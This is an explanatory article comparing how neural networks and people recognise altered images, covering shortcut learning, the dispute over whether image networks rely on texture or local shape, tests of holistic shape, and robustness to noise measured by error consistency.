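# How neural networks and people differ in interpreting altered images, sounds and text

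## How networks learn cues from data, and how they can be compared fairly with people

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence, into an answer. Engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until most of the answers are right, so nobody writes down the rule the network applies. On several standard tests of object recognition, networks now score higher than people. But networks and people can respond differently when the input is altered. A network may change its answer because of a sticker or a slight blur that people ignore, or keep its answer when people would change theirs. Researchers call any change to the input, deliberate or natural, a perturbation, and they use perturbations to find out which cues a network's answers depend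 on. This matters because hospitals and carmakers use networks in decisions where a wrong answer can injure someone.

### Training on labelled examples

To train a network to name the animal in a photograph, people first collect photographs and label each one with the right answer. The network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, start at random values, so its first answers are guesses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the training cycle in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The network makes a prediction for an example, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. After many rounds, developers test the network on photographs they kept out of training, usually a random share of the same collection.

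A feature is any measurable property of the input that the network uses to decide, such as a green area, a curved edge or the overall brightness. Nothing in the training cycle indicates which features are relevant. The loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so training strengthens any feature that brings the prediction closer to the label.

For example, suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cows and many photographs of other animals. Grass is visible in 950 of the cow photographs, but the cow's outline is clear in only 920, because some cows are lying down or standing behind a fence. Both cues are equally rare in the photographs of other animals. The rule "grass means cow" then identifies 95% of the cows and the rule "cow-shaped outline means cow" identifies 92%, so a learner that has to rely on one cue will rely on grass. The grass rule also identifies about 95% of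 the cows in held-out photographs from the same collection, so this test doesn't reveal a problem. In 1,000 photographs of cows on a beach, the outline rule should still find about 920 cows, while the grass rule finds none.

A real network can combine cues, so it could use the outline for cows that are not on grass. But only 50 in 1,000 photographs train it to do so, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once a simple predictor works.

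The percentages also leave out how easily a network can extract each feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated this property, called availability, from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature predicts the label. They generated artificial data with two features. One matched the label 90% of the time, and the other matched it less often but had an amplified signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on the less predictive feature. The researchers measured excess reliance as a network's reliance on the easier feature minus the reliance a statistically optimal classifier would show on the same data. Linear models had little excess reliance, one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square predicted the label, and a standard image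 network tended to rely on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when its colour was less predictive. Grass usually covers more of a photograph than the cow does, so a network might well rely on grass even if the percentages in the example were swapped.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few photographs through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

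That is an anecdote, but the same researchers also measured the effect of unfamiliar places using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those sites and at nine new ones with a similar mix of species. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of pictures from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Scenery therefore explains part of the problem, but even with most of it removed, the error rate was more than twice as high at the new sites, where the lighting and cameras may also differ. Researchers still use the pictures to test recognition in unfamiliar regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which introduces a model for wildlife images.

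### Shortcuts, and what "bias" means

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule, such as "grass means cow", that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. They classify decision rules by the data on which the rules work. Most conceivable rules do not even fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on held-out examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut also works on the held-out examples but fails on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. The intended solution works on all three. Researchers therefore cannot use a good score on held-out data to distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however large the test.

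Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. People sort such pictures by shape, but nothing in the training set could have shown that shape, rather than position, was the intended cue. Animals can also rely on unintended cues. The researchers recount a story of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

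They add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut. So the data are only part of the explanation. The word "bias" needs some care, since people use it for at least three things.

Dataset bias lies in the set of examples. Cows mostly stand on grass, for instance, so most photographs of cows contain grass. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a larger set does not remove this bias, because a million photographs taken in the usual places repeat the usual backgrounds.

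Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. It comes from the architecture (the network's layout), the loss function and the optimiser. Convolution makes it hard for a network to use position, and the standard optimisers tend towards simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues count the training data as a fourth ingredient, which is reasonable because all four interact. When repairing a network, it still helps to know whether to change the data or one of the other three.

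Most people use "bias" to mean social prejudice. Amazon built a hiring tool on records of past human decisions, and it favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. The model learned a predictive cue from its training data, just as a model learns to rely on grass, but here the cue tracks a group of people and the error harms them. "Learned bias" covers both cases and means any leaning towards certain cues or answers that a model acquired from its training data.

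Experiments on altered inputs often use three kinds of network. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters across the whole picture and combines the results into larger patterns. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch, so it can relate distant parts of a scene directly. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together as input and produces text, so a user can ask it questions in ordinary words.

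### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A network that relies on different cues than people do can go wrong in two opposite ways. Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer to an input $x$, $h(x)$ is people's answer, and $x'$ is the altered input. We assume that the network and people agree on the original input, so $f(x) = h(x)$.

- Over-sensitivity: $h(x') = h(x)$ but $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Nothing that matters to people has changed, and the network's answer changes anyway.
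- Under-sensitivity: $f(x') = f(x)$ but $h(x') \neq h(x)$. People see that the answer should change, and the network's answer stays put.

A network that identifies cows by the grass around them makes two kinds of error. It fails to recognise a cow on a beach, and it labels an empty meadow "cow". Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The two errors often share a cause, because a network that relies on one feature neglects others.

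Research long concentrated on over-sensitivity, especially to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a model fail. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that several types of network were also too invariant, giving the same answers across a wide range of changes relevant to the task. They attributed this to the standard loss function, which does not require a network to use all the relevant information once it has enough to get the label right.

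Training a network to ignore harmless changes can also make it miss changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small, harmless changes were easier to fool with changes that altered the right answer than classifiers without that training. Such training may teach a network to ignore every change below a certain size, including the few that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally defines both failures, reacting to harmless changes and missing meaningful ones, for changes up to a fixed size. It also provides a task for studying the trade-off rigorously and argues that adding suitably altered examples to the training data may reduce both failures.

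### What makes a comparison with people fair

Both definitions depend on $h(x)$, the human answer, which varies with how an experimenter asks for it. To address this, the psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge, but poor motor control hides it. Sometimes a fairer test confirms that the competence is missing. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language so that its vocal tract could not be the obstacle, and it still never acquired the grammar.

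Firestone wants the same care taken with machines, and suggests three ways to do this: giving the machine human limitations, such as a simulated retina; giving people the machine's limitations; or, where neither is possible, adapting the task to each. Geirhos and colleagues warn against inferring too much from success, by crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. This is compatible with Firestone's warning, which concerns what to infer from failure.

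Competence that doesn't show in a network's answers is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the network. The reason for a failure still matters to them, because a failure caused by an awkward test may disappear with a better set-up, whereas a missing competence is likely to cause trouble again elsewhere.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turned similar concerns into a checklist:

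1. Isolate the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Align the experimental conditions, and state any differences that remain.
3. Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms. That a mechanism solves a task does not show that people use it, or that nothing else would work.
4. Test whether a finding holds beyond the particular task and images.
5. Resist human bias, the habit of treating the human way of solving a problem as the only one.

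A case study by Funke and colleagues shows how much the second check can matter. Ullman and colleagues had cropped and coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while machine accuracy on the same fragments fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses critical features that the machines lacked. But people's responses had determined which fragments went into the test. When Funke and colleagues used a similar search to find a network's own smallest recognisable fragments, its drop was 0.99. The measures differ slightly, because the human figure counts people who answered correctly and the network's is the probability it assigned to the right answer. Both people and the network therefore show a sudden collapse, but the fragments that carry the information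 differ between them. Firestone regards that remaining difference as less fundamental, and he may be right for theories of vision, but it is the one that matters for predicting how an altered image will affect a network's answer.

Answer options can distort a comparison between networks and people. Many image networks must pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a pattern looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels for odd, noise-like images, people chose the network's label more often than chance.

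Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, controlled for this by giving people and models the same two labels for each picture. They also varied the viewing time. The pictures showed 51 everyday objects, upright or rotated. With unlimited time, people identified 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly, compared with 70.1% for the best of five image-only networks. When people saw the picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell sharply towards that of the networks. A comparison that omits the viewing time can therefore mislead readers about who is better. Viewing time should matter because, as *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes, a network that passes a picture through its layers once takes the same time over every picture, whereas people need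 longer the further an object is turned from upright.

Ollikka and colleagues had picked nearly half of the rotated views because they fooled another network, which could bias the test against machines. On the remaining rotated views, the best image-only network's accuracy rose to 82%, while people scored close to 100%. One vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 97.7% on rotated objects, so even in 2024 not every model had this weakness. Even when people had only a glimpse, to match the networks' viewing time, they made different mistakes from the image-only networks.

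Lifelong experience is harder to equalise between people and networks. Firestone's example of a difference that survives fair testing was judging whether two simple shapes are the same. People learn one such problem from about six examples, while the best CNN in an earlier study stayed near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger CNN that had already learned from ordinary photographs, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 examples. Firestone knew of this work and considered the method inefficient brute force. With only 1,000 examples, the network did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones. But counting examples cannot settle whether the difference survives a fair test, because adults have decades of visual experience before they see those six examples, and nobody knows how a human visual system would do if it had to start from nothing.

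Comparisons between people and language models can also be unfair if the two receive different instructions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this kind of mismatch as one way comparisons go wrong.

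## Pictures in which shape and texture conflict

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct label does not show which one a network used. Researchers can separate the two cues by making pictures in which they conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a picture with the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People call it a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. For the altered picture, its top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%).

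### The cue-conflict test

The researchers built a set of 1,280 such pictures. They chose 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car, cat and clock. They then collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, a texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side.

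A program then merged an object picture with a texture picture by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the local patterns and colours of another. It produced five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The researchers did not analyse the 80 of these 1,280 pictures in which both cues came from the same category. They had also replaced any source picture that one of their four networks got wrong, because we learn little from a network's answer to a cat with elephant skin if the network cannot recognise elephant skin on its own.

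Ten people saw all the pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text of the paper gives 300), followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks received the same pictures. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

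When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also leaned towards texture, as did one trained on a different photo collection. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still leaned substantially towards shape.

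Geirhos and colleagues also tested pictures without texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But networks trained on photographs had never seen a line drawing, so they may have failed because this kind of picture was unfamiliar. To reduce this problem, the researchers designed the conflict pictures to look more like natural images.

### What shape bias counts

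Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of all decisions that follow either shape or texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network labels 1,000 conflict pictures. It names the shape in 150, the texture in 450, and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%. The formula doesn't include the 400 other answers, so their number doesn't affect the result. The first row below shows this network, and the other two are invented for comparison.

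| Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias | Pictures named by shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 450 | 400 | 25% | 15% |
| 15 | 45 | 940 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 700 | 50% | 15% |

The second network hardly recognises anything, yet has the same shape bias as the first. The third recognises shapes no better than the first, but its shape bias is twice as high because it is worse at recognising textures.

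This affects real results, because a substantial fraction of the pictures used by Geirhos and colleagues seemed hard for people and networks alike, as they note. A PLOS ONE paper of May 2026, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, shows how poorly the ratio can reflect actual recognition. Its pictures combined the outer contour of one object with the texture of another. Five top-performing networks classified them correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so their shape bias was about 56%, which sounds nearly balanced. People classified them correctly by shape in 87% of trials. The experimenters told people which cue to name, but scored networks on the probability they gave to each cue. That difference can hardly explain why people's score for shape alone was higher than the networks' scores for shape and texture added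 together.

### Training networks towards shape

Networks may favor texture partly because ImageNet does not require them to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process a picture only in small squares and cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If so, texture is a shortcut, like using the grass in the background to recognize cows.

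To remove the shortcut, the researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A photograph of a lemur kept its layout but took on the painting's brushwork, so its texture no longer predicted the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the test pictures, so that a network could not do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks. The 9 × 9 BagNet reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted pictures. ResNet-50, trained and tested on them, reached 79.0%, and its shape bias on the conflict pictures rose from 22% to 81%.

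The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network trained only on repainted ones got its first guess right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then again on the ordinary one raised this to 76.7% and also made the network better at locating objects in a separate test. Networks trained on repainted pictures were also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to their use of shape.

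Milder changes to the training pictures can have a similar effect. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that augmentation, meaning random alterations to the training pictures, influenced shape bias more than architecture did. Blurring, for example, removes fine surface patterns but leaves large contours, so a network that sees many blurred pictures benefits less from learning textures such as fur. The amount of data may matter as well. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes a comparison of 52 models in which the ones trained on the most data made the most human-like errors.

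### The objection that the networks were using local shape

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) accept that networks and people gave different answers to the conflict pictures, but dispute the explanation. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they find three faults in the original test.

1. The texture cue contains more than texture. It carries colour, and it also carries small pieces of shape. The "bottle texture" is an obvious case, since a picture of many bottles is full of bottle outlines. A network that answers "bottle" may be recognising those.
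2. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage through area alone.
3. People answered by clicking on icons, and the icons show outlines. Someone unsure whether to name the shape or the surface might simply match the outline.

Two control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues bear on these points. In one, they cut textures to fit inside an object's silhouette and left the background white. The networks favoured texture less strongly in these pictures, as expected if the second fault is real, although Geirhos and colleagues considered the pictures harder to interpret. In the other, people had to name the texture but still often chose the shape. This suggests a strong habit of choosing shape, but Burgert and colleagues could reply that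 the icons were the same.

Burgert and colleagues also object more generally that a network's choice between two conflicting cues shows which cue is more salient, not necessarily which one it depends on in ordinary pictures. They therefore propose removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy is left.

The experiment used 800 pictures, 50 from each of 16 categories. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any picture. They chose from written category names rather than icons and could also click "not clear".

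The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 appears twice, once with basic training and once with modern training, which is longer and uses stronger augmentation. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
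|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when images lost much of their texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs mainly use local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Better training more than doubled the 28% without a change of architecture. Newer architectures don't always do better, since EfficientNet kept only 24.0%. Earlier studies found that vision transformers are less biased towards texture than CNNs, and attributed this to their ability to relate distant patches. In this test, a plain vision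 transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so this advantage may come more from training than people assumed.

The comparison between 28% and 80% is weaker than it looks because the two alterations were not equally severe. At nearly the same settings, Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left 52% of the texture on their scale, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A network might well lose more accuracy if the filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. They acknowledge that some texture survives the filter, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the blocks, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

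Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, since people and networks saw the same alteration. With texture suppressed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So this older network depended on texture more than people do, even if it also depended on local shape. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this column supports, at least for that network.

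Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on satellite, aerial and medical images. It relied more heavily on texture in the satellite and aerial images, which makes sense when the classes include fields and residential areas. On several sets of medical images, it relied strongly on colour. Because the network's preference for certain features changes so much with the training images, it is hard to attribute to the architecture alone.

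### Outlines with nothing inside, or the wrong thing inside

Removing a cue shows how much a network needs it, but not how well the network can manage with that cue alone. For overall shape, the two may be quite different. In the shuffling test, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, even though they can use an object's outline. They can also recognise a dog from its head, so they lose little when the outline is gone.

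In September 2026, *iScience* published a study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues that tests recognition by outline more directly. According to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur without any contour, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but destroyed the outline. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* reports that Biyu He, a researcher at New York University, said no model had fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition.

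In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People named them easily, but most of the networks failed. cash.ch lists some of their answers for cats and butterflies: crossword puzzle, window screen, chain mail and nematode. Some of these errors may be excusable, since the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels with no "cat made of crosses", and "chain mail" does describe the filling. But the networks could have chosen a kind of cat, and people easily saw that the filling was irrelevant. In the terms used earlier, the networks were over-sensitive to the pattern inside an unchanged outline.

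The press reports show the direction of the gap but give no accuracy figures. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) give some figures for a related task. They showed 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, with the contours broken into fragments. People and networks were perfect on the full-colour originals. On the fragments, people scored between roughly 20% and 80%, depending on how much of the contour remained, while most networks stayed only slightly above chance (about 8%) at every level. Some networks did poorly even with complete contours, so part of the difficulty may be that line drawings were unfamiliar to them, as Geirhos and colleagues suspected of the line drawings in their own study. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares visual grouping in people and models, also uses filled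 silhouettes to isolate overall shape.

Networks can also fail in the opposite direction, by being under-sensitive to a rearranged outline. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped the lower half and joined the halves again. This disrupted the arrangement of the parts but kept the local contours. It made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the networks' answers.

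### Whether the two studies disagree

Kato and He's results may be compatible with those of Burgert and colleagues, although press accounts of the first study say that networks rely heavily on textures and the title of the second contradicts this. cash.ch's account of Kato and He's work mentions "local details" as well as surface patterns and textures, and Burgert and colleagues also emphasise local details. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, had already tested a description that would fit both studies, in which networks respond to the local features of a contour, such as a corner or a curve, but have no access to the shape as a whole.

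Much of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, which includes a wall of bottles. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so they count the outline of each small bottle as local shape. When a network answers "bottle" for a car-shaped picture filled with the bottle pattern, Geirhos and colleagues count a texture decision, while Burgert and colleagues would suspect a decision based on local shape. Neither group thinks that the network used the outline of the car.

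Burgert and colleagues' pictures keep many cues at once, so a network can score well on them without being able to recognize a silhouette. Their data are therefore compatible with Kato and He's finding of a weakness in overall shape, but do little to test it.

The disagreement seems real in two places. The first is the test with crosses, which are a texture by anyone's definition and dominated most networks' answers. Burgert and colleagues could object that this test again sets cues against each other and so measures salience. That is a fair objection for ordinary photographs, but it is less reassuring for someone whose network may be given an object with an unusual surface. The second concerns models trained on pictures and text together. CLIP came within one or two percentage points of people in most columns of the table above, and within about three in the other. cash.ch reports that such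 models in Kato and He's study were more human-like overall but lost their advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or stood alone. Shuffled squares and rows of small copies disrupt shape in different ways, which may explain the difference, but nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

### The same pieces in a different order

An ideal test of overall shape would hold every local cue constant. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, came close with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator that builds a picture out of noise in many small steps can produce such pairs. At each step, it computes one correction that makes the first arrangement look more like its target and another that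 does the same for the second, then applies both.

The researchers' measure, the configural shape score, is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly. A model that only counts the pieces and ignores their positions cannot get both right, because it has no basis for giving the two pictures different answers. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot go up just because a model has become worse at using texture.

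Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found that their scores varied widely, with the best approaching human performance. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The other high scorers were also transformers, trained either with text or on pictures without labels. CNNs trained on billions of pictures were not among the top scorers, so a large amount of data is apparently not enough.

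Networks trained on repainted pictures or on adversarial examples had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks, but their configural shape scores were low and hardly different from those of ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues' network stopped following texture and named many more of the test pictures by shape, a rise from 22% to 81%, but these results suggest it may have done so using local pieces of contour, without learning how the pieces fit together.

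To find out where this ability comes from, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the picture DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%, could combine. When each patch could use information only from patches at most one or two steps away, the score collapsed, most of all when the restriction was in the middle layers. Allowing only more distant patches barely changed the score. DINOv2 therefore recognises these arrangements by combining information across large distances in the picture.

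That finding lends some support to *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper arguing that the texture bias of purely feed-forward CNNs comes from their architecture and that neither more data nor augmentation will fix it. Kayyam works for BrainChip, a company that sells AI hardware, and may have an interest in the paper's call for new architectures. The repainting experiment is evidence against the argument as it applies to shape bias, because it changed only the training pictures. The argument is stronger when applied to arrangement, where repainting hardly helped. But architecture can't fully explain the results there either, because two transformers of similar design scored 23.6% and 77.8% after different training.

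### Learning from blurred pictures first

Children develop a preference for shape without being shown pictures with altered textures. Their eyesight starts out blurry, with weak contrast and poor colour, and improves over years. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tests whether this sequence helps a network by training ResNet-50 on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improve as human vision does with age. This resembles using blur as augmentation, but the order matters because large shapes are nearly all the network can learn from at first, and fine texture becomes available only later.

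On pictures with conflicting cues, the resulting network had a far higher shape bias than the same architecture with ordinary training. Its shape bias was also higher than that of every other model compared, including CNNs, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and large vision-language models. The order of its training material allowed a fairly small and old design to surpass much larger models on this measure.

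The researchers say the gap to human-level shape bias is closed, but they set that level at 88%, the average for children aged four to six. The adults tested by Geirhos and colleagues scored 95.9%. The measure is also still a ratio, and repainting can raise a network's score a great deal while leaving it almost unable to tell a wolf from an elephant made of the same pieces. Testing the network that had the childlike training on the visual anagrams would show whether it has learned how the parts of an object fit together.

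## Noisy, blurred and filtered photographs

All cameras sometimes produce grainy, blurred or washed-out pictures. These flaws don't change the subject of the photograph, so a network that changes its answer because of them is over-sensitive, at least while people can still name the object. The networks of 2018 often did this. Many newer ones are as accurate as people on degraded pictures, but they don't necessarily fail on the same pictures. If a person and a network each misname 20 pictures out of 100, they may misname the same 20 or two entirely different sets. The less their errors overlap, the less people can rely on their own eyesight to guess when a network will go wrong.

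### Twelve distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) degraded photographs in twelve ways. They removed the colours or swapped them, lowered the contrast, rotated the picture, or added uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. Low-pass filtering blurred the picture, leaving only its coarse structure, and high-pass filtering left only fine detail such as edges. The other five altered the picture's statistics or scrambled it in more technical ways.

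As in the cue-conflict test, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments and gave 82,880 answers in total. Three CNNs trained on ImageNet did the same task.

People and networks did about equally well when colours were removed or swapped. People were slightly more accurate at low contrast and on two of the technical distortions, and had a larger lead on uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the remaining three distortions. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that at one level of uniform noise, people still got 50–60% of the pictures right, while all three networks were close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. As the pictures got worse, the networks also began to favour certain answers. Under strong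 noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

An obvious remedy is to train networks on distorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time, and each of the resulting networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had practised. The architecture could therefore cope with noise. But the skill seldom carried over to other distortions, and sometimes the training made a network worse at them. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns random pixels black or white. It looks much like uniform noise to the eye, yet a network trained on either one was close to guessing on the other. (The researchers had only informal evidence that people would find the two equally hard.)

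Training on many distortions didn't solve this. Two more networks were each trained on eight distortions and handled all eight well, but scored only 11–14% on the one kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The networks seem to have taken a shortcut by learning the statistics of each particular noise, whereas people can recognise objects through confetti the first time they see it. Since the number of possible distortions is unlimited, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that training on examples could ever cover them all. Carmakers face the same problem when their vision systems have to work in fog.

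### Counting the mistakes that two observers share

To find out whether two observers fail on the same pictures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the accuracies of the two observers, and let $c_{obs}$ be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Even observers with nothing in common will agree on some pictures by chance, and the expected share is

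$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors already used for agreement between raters. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount that perfect agreement would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A negative value means the observers fail on the same pictures less often than chance would predict.

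Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on a fraction 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pictures. If they actually agree in this way on 76 pictures, then $\kappa$ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Counting shared mistakes gives the same result. Each makes 20 mistakes, and they share 8 of them. Chance alone would give 4 shared mistakes and perfect agreement would give 20, so they share 4 more than chance out of a possible 16.

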